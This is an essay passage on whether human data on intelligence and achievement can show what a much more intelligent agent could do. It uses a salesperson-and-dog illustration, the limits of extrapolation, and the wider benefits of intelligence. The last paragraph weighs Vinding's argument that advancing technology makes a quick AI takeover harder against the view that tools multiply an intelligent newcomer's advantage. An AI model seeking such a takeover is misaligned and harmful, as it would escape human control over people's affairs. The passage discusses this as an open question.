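A weak correlation between test ability and sales among people is compatible with a much larger difference in intelligence having an enormous effect. Suppose the salespeople average 200 sales a week, and we add to the study one dog for each of them. The dogs sell nothing. Whether the seller is a human or a dog now accounts for about 95 per cent of the variation in sales, although test ability accounted for only a tenth of it among the humans. The correlation of 0.31 therefore doesn't show that a vastly more intelligent agent would achieve little more than we do.

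The comparison with dogs doesn't prove the opposite either. Dogs are less intelligent than salespeople, but they also have paws, can't speak, and have no customers who would trust them with a payment. Because species differ in many ways at once, we can't tell from comparing them how much each difference contributed. Studies of people isolate the effect of ability better, because the participants have similar bodies and live under the same laws, but they cover only a small range of ability.

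Extending a trend beyond that range is guesswork. If each standard deviation adds ten sales, a salesperson ten standard deviations above average would make 100 more than average, provided the trend stayed linear. But it might bend upwards if such a person found a way of selling that nobody had imagined, or flatten because the town has only so many customers. Lubinski's evidence makes a plateau within the human range unlikely, at least for the kinds of achievement he measures, but that range ends with the most able people who have ever lived. Data from within it cannot show what happens beyond it, just as small increases in intelligence could not show which economy's output levels off and which economy's grows without limit.

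Comparing individuals also misses much of what intelligence does for everybody. Jenner's vaccine protected people with low test scores as well as people with high ones, so a study correlating scores with health would not detect the benefit of his thinking. Garett Jones's finding that IQ matters more for nations than for individuals may partly reflect such shared benefits. Similarly, a new and much more intelligent agent might raise what everyone achieves without gaining much of an advantage over them.

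Finally, the rise of human beings over other animals is a single case, and it happened in unusual circumstances. When people began to invent spears, laws and telephones, no other species had them. A more intelligent newcomer today would find them already in use. Vinding thinks this makes a quick takeover by AI harder as technology advances, since the newcomer has more to master and its rivals are more capable. The person Vinding was answering thought it makes a takeover easier, because tools multiply the advantage intelligence gives. Telephones, for example, help a swindler reach more people in a day, but they also help anyone who wants to warn them. Either effect could be larger.
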